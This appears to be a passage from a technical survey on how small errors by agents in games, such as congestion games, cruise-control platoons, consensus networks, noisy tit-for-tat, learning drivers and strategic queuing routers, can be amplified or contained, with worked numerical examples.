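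Even for linear congestion games, the figure of 2.5 holds only if the constant term b in each cost function is at least zero. A cost function can violate this condition and still always be positive. For example, if a machine needs one second for each job and one second to reset between jobs, the cost to each of x users is 2x − 1, so b is −1. Piliouras and colleagues proved that once b can be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two agents and only positive costs. In their example, the agents need to choose different options. One way of splitting up costs each agent 1, and the other costs each agent w, which can be any number above 1. Both are equilibria, because a clash would cost each agent w + 1. The whole loss is ordinary inefficiency, since neither agent makes an error.

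The ratio also depends on losses that nobody can influence. Adding an unavoidable 98 minutes to each driver's trip doesn't change their incentives, but it lowers their price of anarchy from 1.33 to 1.005. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) raise a related problem in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*. If agents' payoffs have no common scale, rescaling one agent's payoffs changes both the price of anarchy and the smoothness constants. The three researchers multiply payoffs instead of adding them, so the resulting bounds don't depend on each agent's scale.

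### How fragile the worst cases are

The standard worst cases need finely balanced costs. In the original three-program game, without the set-up time, each program is exactly indifferent between its two plans when the others use long plans. If each of the others uses its short plan with probability q, the short plan becomes better by 4q seconds, so any experimentation by the others gives a program a reason to leave the bad equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues proved that learning which steadily moves towards lower-cost actions leads away from this equilibrium, and that the worst cases in other well-known examples are also unstable. This is a good reason to expect typical results to be better than the bound, but it is weaker if agents rarely experiment, as in the game with actions A, B and C.

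*The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021) studies games where agents choose targets and the group gets the value of every target that at least one agent covers. If each agent's payoff is the value it adds, these games satisfy the payoff version of smoothness, and ε-equilibria achieve at least (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of the best total. That is 50% for exact agents and 47% at ε = 0.1. If k agents can't see the others and assume they are alone, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1). This perception error can be large, because an agent may credit itself with the full value of a target that others have already covered.

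For example, one shared target is worth 1, and ten agents with failed radios each have another target worth 0.9 that only they can reach. An eleventh agent can reach only the shared target. All eleven choose the shared target and get a total of 1, when they could have had 10. If each private target were worth 0.1 more, the best outcome would be an equilibrium. Seaton and Brown call the total increase needed D, which is 1 here, and prove that the group gets at least 1/(1 + k − D) of the best total for D up to k − 1. The group can therefore do as badly as 1/(k + 1) of the best total only in games very close to one where the best outcome is an equilibrium.

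In these games, action errors partly offset the perception errors. Seaton and Brown simulated agents that usually choose the target they think best but sometimes choose another, more often when the difference in value is small. They also gave each agent three worthless targets, so that random choices could lower the total. With D = 1 and almost no noise in these choices, the group got about 9% of the best total. With moderate noise it got about 46%, because agents often tried their slightly less valuable private targets. With still more noise, agents chose the worthless targets too often and the total fell again.

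## Errors that grow as agents respond to one another

The smoothness guarantees hold only when every agent's regret is low, either in a settled state or on average over many rounds. While a group is still adjusting, one agent's error changes the situation the others respond to, and their responses can make the error larger.

Suppose 100 agents each choose a number, and each agent's best response is *a* times the average of the others' numbers, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The only equilibrium is all of them choosing 0. Now suppose each agent always chooses e more than its best response. Starting from 0, they all choose e, then e + ae, then e + ae + a²e, approaching e/(1 − a). With a = 0.95 and e = 0.1, the group reaches 0.8 after ten rounds and approaches 2.0, twenty times the error. With a = 0.5, it would approach only 0.2. At a = 1, the agents' numbers rise by 0.1 every round without limit.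 Above 1, even an error made only once keeps growing, as it does between pricing programs that each multiply the other's price by too much.

The number *a* is the feedback gain, and testing one agent's regret doesn't reveal it. If an agent's loss is its squared distance from its best response, its regret is 0.01 whether the group ends up at 0.2 or at 2.0. The 100 network programs had a gain of 0 because each program's best choice was 1 whatever the others sent, so their errors added up without feeding back.

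Feedback multiplies the group's average error, which is smaller when the agents' errors are independent and partly cancel. Among 100 agents, independent errors of ±0.1 typically average about 0.01. A gain of 0.95 multiplies the average by 20, so it grows to 0.2, compared with 2.0 if all the agents share the same error of 0.1. The gain is negative when agents avoid what the others do, as drivers avoid a crowded road. A gain of −0.95 shrinks the shared error of 0.1 to about 0.05. But if the gain is below −1 and all the agents move at once, they overshoot by more in every round.

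### Cruise control on the road

Cars in a line pass errors backwards from one to the next. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to its distance from the car ahead. Engineers call a line of such cars string stable if a small change of speed at the front shrinks on its way to the back. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. Each car followed another that drove a set pattern of speeds. The researchers then fitted a model to each car in which its acceleration is

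k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed).

Each car aims to keep a gap equal to a fixed distance plus the distance it travels in t seconds, and its sensors lag by up to a second. Every car was string unstable at both its closest and its widest following setting, meaning that changes in speed would grow as they passed from each car to the one behind.

Ignoring the lag makes the result easy to check. Without the lag, the model damps speed changes of every frequency only if k₁t² + 2k₂t is at least 2, but the fitted values give between 0.3 and 0.9. To reach 2, the cars would have needed to react more strongly or keep a longer distance.

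To confirm the finding, Gunter and colleagues drove seven cars of one model behind a lead car, all at the closest following-distance setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each car behind it braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. That took it below its system's minimum speed, so the system handed control back to the driver. On average, each car slowed by about 1.23 times as much as the one in front. At that rate, a test with only two cars would show the follower slowing by about 7.4 mph instead of 6, which looks harmless.

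Engineers have designed string-stable systems, so well-designed cars can avoid this loss. The platoon test also covered only one model at one setting, and the dip grew much more slowly in simulations of the same model at its widest setting. An earlier study of a luxury electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), found that some disturbances die out in a moderately long line even when the system is string unstable. Human drivers also create traffic jams without an outside cause, and neither study shows that the software is worse than human drivers. The usual remedy is to let the cars share information with one another, as *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) describes.

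### The price of uncertainty

The cruise-control systems amplified disturbances of any cause. In other settings, agents responding to correct costs would never make things much worse, but errors in perceiving those costs can still lead the group to a bad outcome. Balcan and colleagues measure this with the price of uncertainty, the largest factor by which social cost can rise when agents respond in turn to slightly wrong costs. At each step, an adversary chooses which agent moves and distorts the costs that agent sees by a factor of at most 1+ε in either direction. The agent then plays its best response to the distorted costs or, in a looser version, any move that appears to lower its cost (an improving response).

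All the games they studied have a potential, a single number for each state that falls whenever an agent lowers its own cost. When agents see the correct costs, every move lowers the potential until they reach an equilibrium. The potential in these games also stays fairly close to the social cost, so the social cost can't rise far along the way. But an agent that sees slightly wrong costs may make a move that multiplies the potential by up to (1+ε)². With errors of 1% (ε = 0.01), a hundred such moves could multiply it by 7.3.

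These games have good equilibria even under the distorted costs. The agents leave them because the distortions change from step to step, and each move looks worthwhile at the time.

Some of the rise may be ordinary inefficiency rather than the result of errors. Suppose 99 agents, numbered 2 to 100, each have a private site worth 1 divided by their number, and can move to a shared site worth 1, which is split equally among the agents there. If they move in order, agent 2 gives up 1/2 for 1, agent 3 gives up 1/3 for 1/2, and each later agent also gains by moving. Total welfare falls from about 4.2 to 1, although no agent has made an error. The price of uncertainty at ε = 0 measures this part of the loss, and only a rise above that level is due to errors.

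### A driver who counts in binary

An improving response can be dangerous even for one agent acting alone. In an example from Balcan and colleagues, to which we have added specific numbers, a driver chooses between two roads at each of 20 stages. One road always takes 1 minute. The other takes 1 + ε minutes at the first stage, 1 + 2ε at the second, and 1 + 4ε at the third, with the excess doubling at each stage. If we write 0 for a fast road and 1 for a slow one, with the last stage's digit on the left, each route becomes a binary number b, and the trip takes 20 + bε minutes.

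The driver starts on the fastest route, b = 0. Each move to the next-numbered route lengthens the trip by only ε. If the driver overestimates the time on one road of the current route by a factor of 1+ε, and slightly underestimates the time on one road of the next, the next route looks faster. With ε = 0.0001, the driver can go through all the routes in order in about a million moves and end up with a trip of 125 minutes instead of 20.

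A driver who compared all the routes each time would never choose one longer than 20.004 minutes. The driver who accepts any improvement has a perception error of only 0.01% but finishes with a regret of 105 minutes. A small perception error therefore limits regret only if the agent searches all its options.

### Which games resist small errors

The price of uncertainty differs widely between kinds of game.

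- In a **fair cost-sharing game**, agents choose routes through a network and split the cost of each link equally among its users.
- In a **set-covering game**, each agent joins one of the sets open to it, such as a group subscription, and splits its cost with the other members.
- In a **matroid game**, each agent needs several resources, and can turn any selection into any other by swapping one resource at a time.
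- In a **β-nice game**, a social cost of at least 2β times the optimum means that the agents' possible savings from best responses add up to at least a quarter of that cost. Linear congestion games qualify, with β = 2.5.

In the table, n is the number of agents and m is the number of resources. The adversary picks the order of moves except in the last row, where the order is random. The "gap" is the largest ratio between potential and social cost.

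| Game | Best response | Any improving response |
|---|---|---|
| Fair cost-sharing, at least about m agents for each pair of endpoints | Constant, even for large ε | Exponential in m, even for tiny ε |
| Set-covering | Order log n if ε is below about 1/(mn) | Order log n if ε is below about 1/(mn) |
| Matroid | Order of the gap if ε is below about 1/(mn) | Exponential in m, even for tiny ε |
| β-nice | At most 5β times the gap if ε < 1/32 | Can be exponential |

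The result for fair cost-sharing shows that errors can do less damage when many agents share the same endpoints. Let c be the total cost of all the links that anyone has used so far. If 100 agents travel between the same two points, their average cost is at most c/100. An agent that plays a best response therefore won't choose a route whose new links cost much more than c/100, because an existing route would be cheaper. Each time an agent adds new links, c grows by at most a factor of 1 + (1+ε)²/100, where ε is the size of the errors. A network of 100 links allows at most 100 additions, so even errors of 10% can multiply the cost by at most about 3.3. When only a few agents share each pair of endpoints, errors of a constant size can raise the cost in proportion to the number of agents, which is as bad as the worst exact equilibrium.

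In *Algorithmic, Game Theoretic and Learning Theoretic Aspects of Distributed Optimization*, Ehrlich (2016) proved that the price of uncertainty in set-covering games stays logarithmic in the number of sets, m, if ε is below about 1/m², regardless of the number of agents. With ten sets and a million agents, the older bound required errors below about one part in ten million, while Ehrlich's allows about one in a hundred, ignoring constants. For larger errors, Balcan and colleagues constructed set-covering games with n agents in which even best responses raise the cost by a factor of order ε√n/log(1/ε).

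β-nice games have a restoring force. When the social cost is high, many agents have large savings available, so the best response of a randomly chosen agent lowers the potential by more, on average, than small errors can raise it. In linear congestion games, the potential is between half the social cost and all of it, so the gap is 2. The expected social cost therefore never exceeds 25 times its starting value, however many agents there are. That is a loose bound, but it doesn't grow with the group. Ehrlich reports similar resilience for smooth games when the order of moves is random.

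A small change in the rules can remove the limit on how much small errors raise the social cost. Suppose people assign jobs to machines, each wanting a lightly loaded one, and the social cost is the load on the busiest machine. If the machines are identical, errors of size ε can never raise the cost by more than a factor of 2(1+ε). If two machines run different jobs at different speeds, errors of 10% among 200 jobs can raise the cost more than 12,000-fold.

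### One agent that may do anything

Computer scientists call an agent Byzantine if they assume nothing about how it behaves. It may be faulty, hostile or pursuing an unknown aim. Its error can be any size, while every other agent responds perfectly.

Balcan and colleagues show that one Byzantine agent can ruin a set-covering game. Suppose 100 members share a subscription that costs 100, so each pays 1. Each member could instead take out a private subscription for 99. There are also 98 helpers, who can join any of the private subscriptions or use cheap alternatives of their own.

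The helpers start on the first member's private subscription, and the Byzantine agent joins them. If the first member joins too, 100 people split a cost of 99, and each pays 0.99. The member therefore leaves the shared subscription. The Byzantine agent then joins the helpers' alternatives one at a time, which halves the price of each and draws the helpers away. Next it joins the second member's private subscription, which attracts the helpers, and the process repeats.

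In the end, all 100 members have private subscriptions, and the total cost has risen from 199 to 9,900. Nobody wants to go back, because the shared subscription is empty and would cost a lone member 100 instead of 99. But the example depends on the order of moves. After the helpers leave the first member, that member pays 99 and could pay 1 by returning at once, but the adversary doesn't give the member a turn until the shared subscription is empty.

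The β-nice games also resist this kind of disruption. The expected potential stays below 6β times the starting cost if the order of moves is random, if extra agents never lower anyone's cost, and if the Byzantine agents account for at most an eighth of the cost of any state. A single agent that could block every road would exceed the one-eighth limit, so the bound would not apply.

### How a wrong majority travels

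Small misjudgements can spread step by step in consensus games, where each agent has one of two colours and its cost is the number of its neighbours with the other colour. These games are a simple model of opinion in a social network, and perhaps of false consensus among language models. The social cost is the number of links between agents of different colours, plus 1 so that ratios of social costs are defined when everyone agrees. If agents count correctly, they change colour only when most of their neighbours have the other colour, so the number of links between different colours can't rise.

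*The Snowball Effect of Uncertainty in Potential Games* (Balcan, Constantin and Ehrlich, 2011) studies what happens when agents miscount, and Ehrlich's thesis gives the details. The agents form layers, each 1+ε times the size of the last. Every agent is linked to all the agents in the layers just before and after its own.

For example, three neighbouring layers might have 100, 110 and 121 agents, with ε = 0.1. The first layer has turned red, and the other two are still white. An agent in the middle layer has 100 red neighbours and 121 white ones, so it should stay white. If it overestimates the red neighbours by 10% and underestimates the white ones by the same factor, it counts 110 of each and may turn red. Once all 110 agents in its layer have turned red, the agents in the layer of 121 face the same choice between 110 red neighbours and about 133 white ones. After 50 layers, red has spread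 from 100 agents to a layer of more than 11,000, although the agents that switched had more white neighbours than red ones at every step.

If red spread through all the layers, the agents would all agree again and the social cost would be low. The construction therefore uses waves of alternating colour. A small set of agents at the start of the chain changes colour after each wave, and each new wave stops two layers short of the previous one. The layers end up in alternating pairs, two red, then two white, and so on. An agent in a finished layer usually has a neighbouring layer of each colour, so a small miscount is enough to keep it from changing back.

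The group starts with about 1/ε² disagreeing links and finishes with about εn², so the number rises by a factor of order ε³n². Ehrlich also proved that this factor cannot exceed order εn² in any game of this type. For 10,000 agents and errors of 10%, the two results left the worst-case factor anywhere between 100,000 and 10 million, ignoring constants.

A later proof showed that the worst case is of order ε²n², or about 1 million in this example. This upper limit holds when ε is at least of order n^(−1/4), which is about 0.1 for 10,000 agents and 0.03 for a million. Constructions that reach ε²n² also exist for smaller errors, down to roughly n^(−1/2). Where the upper limit holds, halving the agents' errors cuts the worst case to a quarter.

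The proof of the upper limit follows each agent's first change of colour. If an agent agrees with all its neighbours at the start, and z of them are now in the disturbed region of the network, it can change colour only if it has no more than about (1+ε)z neighbours outside that region. Its change therefore replaces z links between the disturbed region and the rest of the network with at most about (1+ε)z new ones. The number of these links grows slowly, and as they spread over more agents, few agents have enough of them for the next large step.

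Errors of this kind can't disturb complete agreement, because an agent can make a move that adds to the disagreement only if it already disagrees with at least 1/(2ε + ε²) neighbours, which means five when ε = 0.1. A Byzantine agent, however, can supply the first disagreement itself. Ehrlich proved that B such agents can raise the cost by a factor of order n√(nB), but no more. Again ignoring constants, one Byzantine agent among 10,000 can do about as much damage as a 10% miscount by every agent, and four can do only twice as much.

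### When nobody chooses the errors

These lower bounds all assume an adversary that knows the game and picks the worst error at every step. Ordinary errors, such as those from a clock that runs slightly fast, aren't chosen to do the most harm. Suppose instead that each agent in the layered network makes independent random errors of up to 10% in each of its two counts, drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and that the layers grow by only 2% at a time. About 31% of the layer next to the red one would then turn red. Agents in the following layer would have far more white neighbours than red ones, a difference too large for a 10% miscount to hide, so the wave would stop.

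A shared error is more dangerous. If every agent overcounts red and undercounts white, red can spread through all the layers. The group then agrees on the wrong colour, which doesn't add to the social cost in this game. The group ends up divided only if the errors reverse between waves.

The assumption about the order of moves is easier to defend. Ehrlich's layered construction works in any order, as long as every agent keeps getting turns, because suitable miscounts can stop an agent from moving too early. Random order doesn't help in every game either. Balcan and colleagues show that in consensus games where some links matter more than others, the price of uncertainty can be (1+ε)^(n/2 − 1) under random order, which is more than 100 for 100 agents and errors of 10%. That result still assumes adversarial misjudgements. Balcan and colleagues left the effect of bounded random misjudgements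 as an open question.

In *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, Chung, Ligett and colleagues studied agents that sample recent rounds and repeat the action that served them best. With a small probability, an agent instead picks an action at random. As this probability approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time in a few states. The price of stochastic anarchy compares the worst of these states with the optimum.

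Their example has the same payoffs as the two-agent game that Piliouras and colleagues used to show that the price of anarchy can be unlimited. Two people each have a job to run on one of two machines. Each job takes 1 minute on the machine that suits it and, say, 100 minutes on the other. Having both jobs on the wrong machines is an exact equilibrium.

Random mistakes get this group out of the bad state. If both people happen to switch in the same round, each job takes 1 minute, and both then repeat the action they just took. Returning to the bad state would take a longer run of mistakes, because both people remember the good rounds for a while. Chung and colleagues proved that the price of stochastic anarchy is 2 for any game of this type with two jobs and two machines. With m machines and any number of jobs, it is still finite but can be at least m + 1.

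This recovery can take a very long time, however. If each of two people makes a random choice once in a thousand rounds, and half of those choices are right, both will switch to the right choice in the same round about once in 4 million rounds. The theorem describes where a group ends up in the long run, so a group that runs for only a few thousand rounds may never get there.

Whether noise helps also depends on how many agents can move at once. In *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, Penna (2015) considered agents that usually play a best response and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would hurt them. For m identical machines, the table shows the worst long-run load on the busiest machine, relative to the lowest possible, as the noise becomes very small.

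| How agents move | Any m | Ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with noise | At most 1.5 | At most 1.5 |
| Exact equilibrium, no noise | 2(1 − 1/(m+1)) | 1.82 |
| Any number at once, with noise | m | 10 |

The bad outcome in the last row occurs because people move simultaneously, which causes the overshooting that a gain below −1 produces. Suppose one machine has slightly more jobs than another. Everyone on the busier machine sees that the other is less loaded, and they may all switch together. The machine they left is now empty, so it attracts everyone in turn, and all the jobs can end up on one machine. Each person chose a best response to the loads at the time, so individual mistakes contribute almost nothing to the outcome.

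Moving at the same time does less harm when agents benefit from making the same choice. Penna also studied people who each choose a link between two points and split its cost with everyone else using it. If one link is cheapest, a small amount of noise leads everyone to it, even when several people can move at once. Without noise, n people could stay forever on a link that costs n times as much.

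Random noise can drive agents away from equilibrium. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies a standard family of learning algorithms under random shocks that continually disturb both the payoffs agents observe and how they update their strategies. In any game and at any level of noise, each agent's strategy comes arbitrarily close to always choosing the same action within a finite time. In matching pennies, each player will therefore at some point be almost certain to show one particular side of the coin, although the equilibrium is to show each side with equal probability.

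## Small mistakes in repeated games and in learning

Agents that meet repeatedly can base each move on earlier rounds, so they can reward cooperation and punish defection. A single mistake can then affect every later round.

### Tit-for-tat with occasional slips

Suppose two agents play the earlier prisoner's dilemma round after round, with no known end. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. *Evolutionary games on graphs* recounts that this strategy became famous by winning computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Without mistakes, both agents cooperate forever and get 3 per round. Neither could do better by switching to another strategy, so this is an exact equilibrium.

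Now suppose each agent makes an action error on one move in a thousand, doing the opposite of what tit-for-tat prescribes. If one agent defects by error, its partner copies the defection in the next round, while the first agent goes back to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5. This continues until the next error, which is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection. Mutual defection also lasts until the next error, which returns the pair to taking turns.

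Each of these phases lasts about 500 rounds on average, because a slip by either agent ends the phase. The agents take turns in every other phase, so they spend half their time taking turns, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting. The four combinations of moves are therefore equally common, and each agent averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25. Rarer slips make the phases longer but don't change their shares, so the long-run average is still 2.25 with one slip in a million moves.

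*The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically even at arbitrarily low noise. *Another side of Tit For Tat. Verifying an article from the 1980s* (Glynatsi, 2017) simulated matches of 500 rounds and found that noisy tit-for-tat players did no better against each other than against an agent moving at random. But the decline takes time. With one slip per thousand moves, a match of 100 rounds has an 82% chance of containing no slips.

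Over a long match, the pair loses 1.5 points per round and slips about twice per thousand rounds, so each slip loses them 750 points. Measured by how often the agents slip, the amplification is very large, and it grows without limit as slips become rarer. But there is no amplification if we measure their errors by regret. An agent that always tried to cooperate would average 2.996 points per round against a tit-for-tat partner, because it would never answer a defection with another. Each tit-for-tat player therefore has a regret of about 0.75 points per round, and the two regrets add up to almost exactly the pair's loss. A developer who only counted slips would miss a problem that measuring regret would reveal.

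The baseline matters here too. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the endless game, and it pays each agent only 1.

### Forgiveness and its price

Molander's remedy was some unconditional generosity. A generous tit-for-tat player cooperates with some probability g even after its partner has defected. If both players forgive one defection in three, a slip leads to an average of three rounds in which one of them defects. The pair loses one point in each of those rounds, so it loses 3 points per slip instead of 750, and each agent averages 2.997.

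The payoffs limit how forgiving an agent can safely be. A partner that defects once gets 5 instead of 3. If it cooperates in the next round, it gets 0 instead of 3 with probability 1 − g, the chance that the agent retaliates. The partner gains nothing on average from defecting once as long as 3(1 − g) is at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. This limit is stricter than the one set by a partner that always defects, which would average 1 + 4g per round and exceed 3 only if g were above 1/2.

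Forgiveness still lowers an agent's payoff against a partner that always defects. An agent with g = 1/3 gets 0.67 per round, compared with 1 if it never forgave. With g = 1/10 it would get 0.9, but two agents with g = 1/10 would lose 10 points after a slip instead of 3.

Frequent errors also limit how often agents can forgive defections and still sustain cooperation. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* models agents that take turns, where cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. With an error rate of ε, an agent that has cooperated can forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/((1 − 2ε)b). If b is three times c, this limit is 67% when errors are very rare and 58% when they affect a tenth of all moves. At the same ratio, no strategy of this kind can sustain cooperation if the error rate is above one third.

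An agent can also show contrition, which means accepting retaliation for its own slip without retaliating in turn. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have. But contrition requires an agent to know that it slipped. An agent that makes a perception error, misreading its partner's cooperation as defection, will think its own retaliation is justified and so will not be contrite.

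Another strategy, win-stay-lose-shift, changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. After a slip, two agents using it both defect once and then both cooperate again, losing 5 points in total. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) notes that a constant defector can easily exploit this strategy. With the payoffs used here, an agent using win-stay-lose-shift would keep returning to cooperation, and the defector would average 3, as much as a cooperating partner gets.

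### Drivers who overreact together

Tit-for-tat needs a mistake to start a feud, but agents that all learn in the same way can move away from a good equilibrium without any random mistakes. In *The route to chaos in routing games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) studied a large crowd of drivers who choose between two roads each day. If a fraction x takes the first road, the travel times are αNx on the first and βN(1 − x) on the second, where N is the total traffic and α + β = 1. In equilibrium, a fraction β takes the first road, both roads take equally long, and the average trip is as short as possible, so the price of anarchy is 1.

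The drivers learn by multiplicative weights, a close relative of the Hedge algorithm. After each day, they multiply their probability of choosing each road by (1 − η) raised to the power of its travel time, and then rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. The number η is the step size. The next day's share on the first road is

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − β))), with a = N ln(1/(1 − η)).

Near the equilibrium, this rule multiplies any deviation by the feedback gain, 1 − aβ(1 − β), each day. When a exceeds 2/(β(1 − β)), the gain falls below −1 and the drivers overshoot. Any fixed step size, however small, leads to overshooting once there is enough traffic.

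For two identical roads, the threshold is a = 8. If each minute of travel time cuts a road's weight by 10% before rescaling, the drivers settle at the equilibrium when the equilibrium trip takes less than 19 minutes. With more traffic, they swing between the roads.

| Equilibrium trip | Share on the first road, on alternate days | Average trip | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 19 minutes | Settles at 50% | Same as equilibrium | 0 |
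| 26.1 minutes | 10% and 90% | 42.8 minutes | 16.7 minutes |
| 44.5 minutes | 1% and 99% | 87.2 minutes | 42.7 minutes |

If the roads differ, growing traffic leads to more complicated behaviour. In one of Chotibut and colleagues' examples, the equilibrium puts 70% of drivers on the first road. As traffic increases, the drivers first repeat a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and eventually their behaviour becomes chaotic. Cycles of every length then exist, and if two crowds start with different shares of drivers on the first road, those shares can repeatedly come close together and then separate. Chotibut and colleagues proved that chaos occurs for every unequal equilibrium split once traffic is heavy enough.

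The ratio of the average trip time to the best possible is 1 + V/(β(1 − β)), where V is the average squared distance between x and its equilibrium value. Since V cannot exceed β(1 − β), the ratio is at most 2 on these roads. With identical roads and enough traffic, the ratio gets arbitrarily close to 2 from almost every starting point.

These drivers are far from optimal, though. Their average regret is NV, the amount by which the average trip exceeds the equilibrium trip. In the second row of the table, a driver who stuck to either road would save 16.7 minutes a day. The whole loss is therefore the drivers' own regret, with no amplification. The low-regret bounds on the price of anarchy still hold, but they are weak when regret is this large.

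The step size looks small only because it applies to each minute of difference in travel time. When 90% of the drivers are on one road, it takes 42 minutes longer than the other, and the drivers cut their odds of taking it by a factor of 81 overnight. A planner who looked only at average traffic would miss the problem, because each road carries 50% of the traffic over time, which is exactly its equilibrium share.

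A smaller step size would solve the problem in this example, since at 7% per minute the drivers would settle at the equilibrium. But someone would need to know the total traffic and set the step size for everyone. The usual theoretical remedy is to shrink the step size over time, which makes average regret fall towards zero. Chotibut and colleagues object that this guarantee depends on the longest possible trip, which grows with traffic. In the 26-minute example, the bound they quote guarantees a regret below one minute only after about 2,000 days, though this is a worst case and regret may fall much sooner. However, if traffic grows in proportion to the square root of time, the crowd can stay chaotic forever even with shrinking steps.

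In some other games, adjusting the rule is not enough. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) constructed two-agent games in which every learning rule in a broad class fails to reach even an ε-equilibrium from some starting points. Their numerical results cover ε up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The rules in this class use no randomness or memory, so the agents' current strategies alone determine their next ones. Rules that use randomness can avoid this failure.

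### Queues that learn where to send their work

When computers must add unfinished work to the next round's work, unlike drivers who start each morning with empty roads, even agents with no regret can do unlimited damage. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, modelled routers that send packets of data to servers. At each step, a router receives a new packet with a fixed probability and sends its oldest waiting packet to a server of its choice. Each server tries to process the oldest packet it receives, succeeds with a fixed probability and sends everything else back. A router learns only whether its own packet got through. Its regret over a period is the number of extra packets it would have cleared by always using the best single server, with the rest of the history unchanged.

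*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) gives an example with two routers that each receive a packet on 51% of steps. One server always succeeds and the other succeeds 49% of the time. If both routers always use the fast server, each clears a packet on about half the steps. Switching to the slow server would reduce that to 49%, so neither router has any regret. But on average 1.02 packets arrive per step and only 1 leaves, so after a million steps about 20,000 packets are waiting.

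If one router sent a tenth of its packets to the slow server, the servers would clear about 1.05 packets per step while both routers had work waiting, and the backlog would stop growing. That router would also benefit, because its competitor's old packets would clear sooner, so its own packets would more often have priority at the fast server. Yet its measured regret would rise, because the fast server would still be the better choice at any given step.

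The usual guarantees fail here because they add up the results of many separate rounds of the same game. In the queues, each choice changes the later rounds, but regret is calculated with the history held fixed, so it leaves out that effect. Small shortfalls also accumulate. The two routers clear 98% of the packets that arrive, and the remaining 2% would be a minor loss if the system started afresh each day. Gaitonde and Tardos point out that unserved packets return to the queue, whereas Monday's traffic jam is gone by Tuesday morning.

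This is an objective error, one of the four kinds of error. The router maximises its chance of success at each step, while its owner wants a short queue. The two aims are nearly the same, and correcting just one router's objective would stabilise the example.

### How much spare capacity the routers need

Gaitonde and Tardos proved that if all routers have low regret with high probability, backlogs stay bounded whenever a central scheduler could handle twice the arrivals. Their proof follows the oldest packets over a long period. A server may spend much of that period processing old packets. If it doesn't, any router that still has old packets could have sent them there with priority over newer ones, so low regret means the router cleared about as many packets elsewhere. In either case, old packets get at least half the capacity of the relevant servers.

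No factor smaller than 2 is enough in general. Suppose ten routers each receive 0.11 packets per step and share one perfect server and nine servers that succeed 9% of the time. If every router uses the perfect server, each clears 0.10 packets per step, more than the 0.09 it would clear by switching alone to another server. The total backlog then grows by 0.1 packets per step, although the servers' combined capacity of 1.81 is 1.65 times the arrivals. Similar examples with more routers bring this ratio arbitrarily close to 2.

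This result requires servers to give priority to old packets. Gaitonde and Tardos showed that if servers instead choose at random among the packets they receive, n routers can remain unstable even with spare capacity of order n^(1/3). Many routers with little traffic can fill the fast servers and crowd out a router with heavy traffic.

Patient routers need less capacity. In Gaitonde and Tardos' second model, each router chooses fixed probabilities for using the servers so as to minimise the long-run growth of its own queue. Every equilibrium is stable with e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity that central scheduling needs. These routers still need spare capacity because they don't coordinate, and short-sightedness can raise the requirement from 1.58 to 2. For example, if many patient routers choose at random among the same number of equal servers, about 37% of the servers receive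 nothing at each step, which leaves only 63% of the total capacity in use.

A designer can also make short-sighted agents take unfinished jobs into account by penalizing them for those jobs. In a different model, *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems* (2023) proves that large enough penalties keep queues stable when agents use no-regret learning.

Recent work shows that the factor of two depends heavily on the servers' design. Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues (2025) studied servers that can each hold one packet and keep trying to process it, in *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers*. With these buffers, a router that receives a packet on half the steps can keep up by alternating between two servers that each succeed a third of the time. Without buffers, no number of such servers would be enough. Abel and colleagues proved that capacity of three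 times the arrival rate is enough if no router receives packets on more than half the steps, even without priority for old packets, and that some systems need at least twice the arrival rate.

In *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, Palma Foster and Tardos (2026) found that the exact factor is 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the highest arrival rate of any router. The factor is 2 when λ is 0.5, but only 1.11 when λ is 0.1 and 1.01 when λ is 0.01.

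A router with a growing backlog has packets accepted on less than a fraction λ of steps. If it has low regret, no single server would have accepted its packets much more often. Every server must therefore be busy at least about a fraction 1 − λ of the time, so together the servers clear at least that fraction of their capacity. If they clear packets faster than new ones arrive, the total backlog shrinks.

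| Servers | Routers | Capacity needed, relative to central scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| No buffer, oldest packet first | Low regret | 2 |
| No buffer, oldest packet first | Patient | 1.58 |
| No buffer, random choice | Low regret | Grows at least as fast as n^(1/3) |
| One-packet buffer, any priority rule | Low regret | 1/(1 − λ) |

These are worst cases, and ordinary learning algorithms can do better. Abel and colleagues simulated three routers using EXP3, a standard algorithm for agents that see only the results of their own choices. Backlogs grew steadily only when arrivals exceeded about 90% of capacity. But Palma Foster and Tardos found that a single router with a persistent backlog, also using EXP3, settled into almost exactly the pattern that produces their worst case, in which a router spreads its packets over the servers at random and sends some to servers whose buffers are still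 full. Even so, any low-regret router with a persistent backlog clears at least 77% as many packets as the best possible policy.

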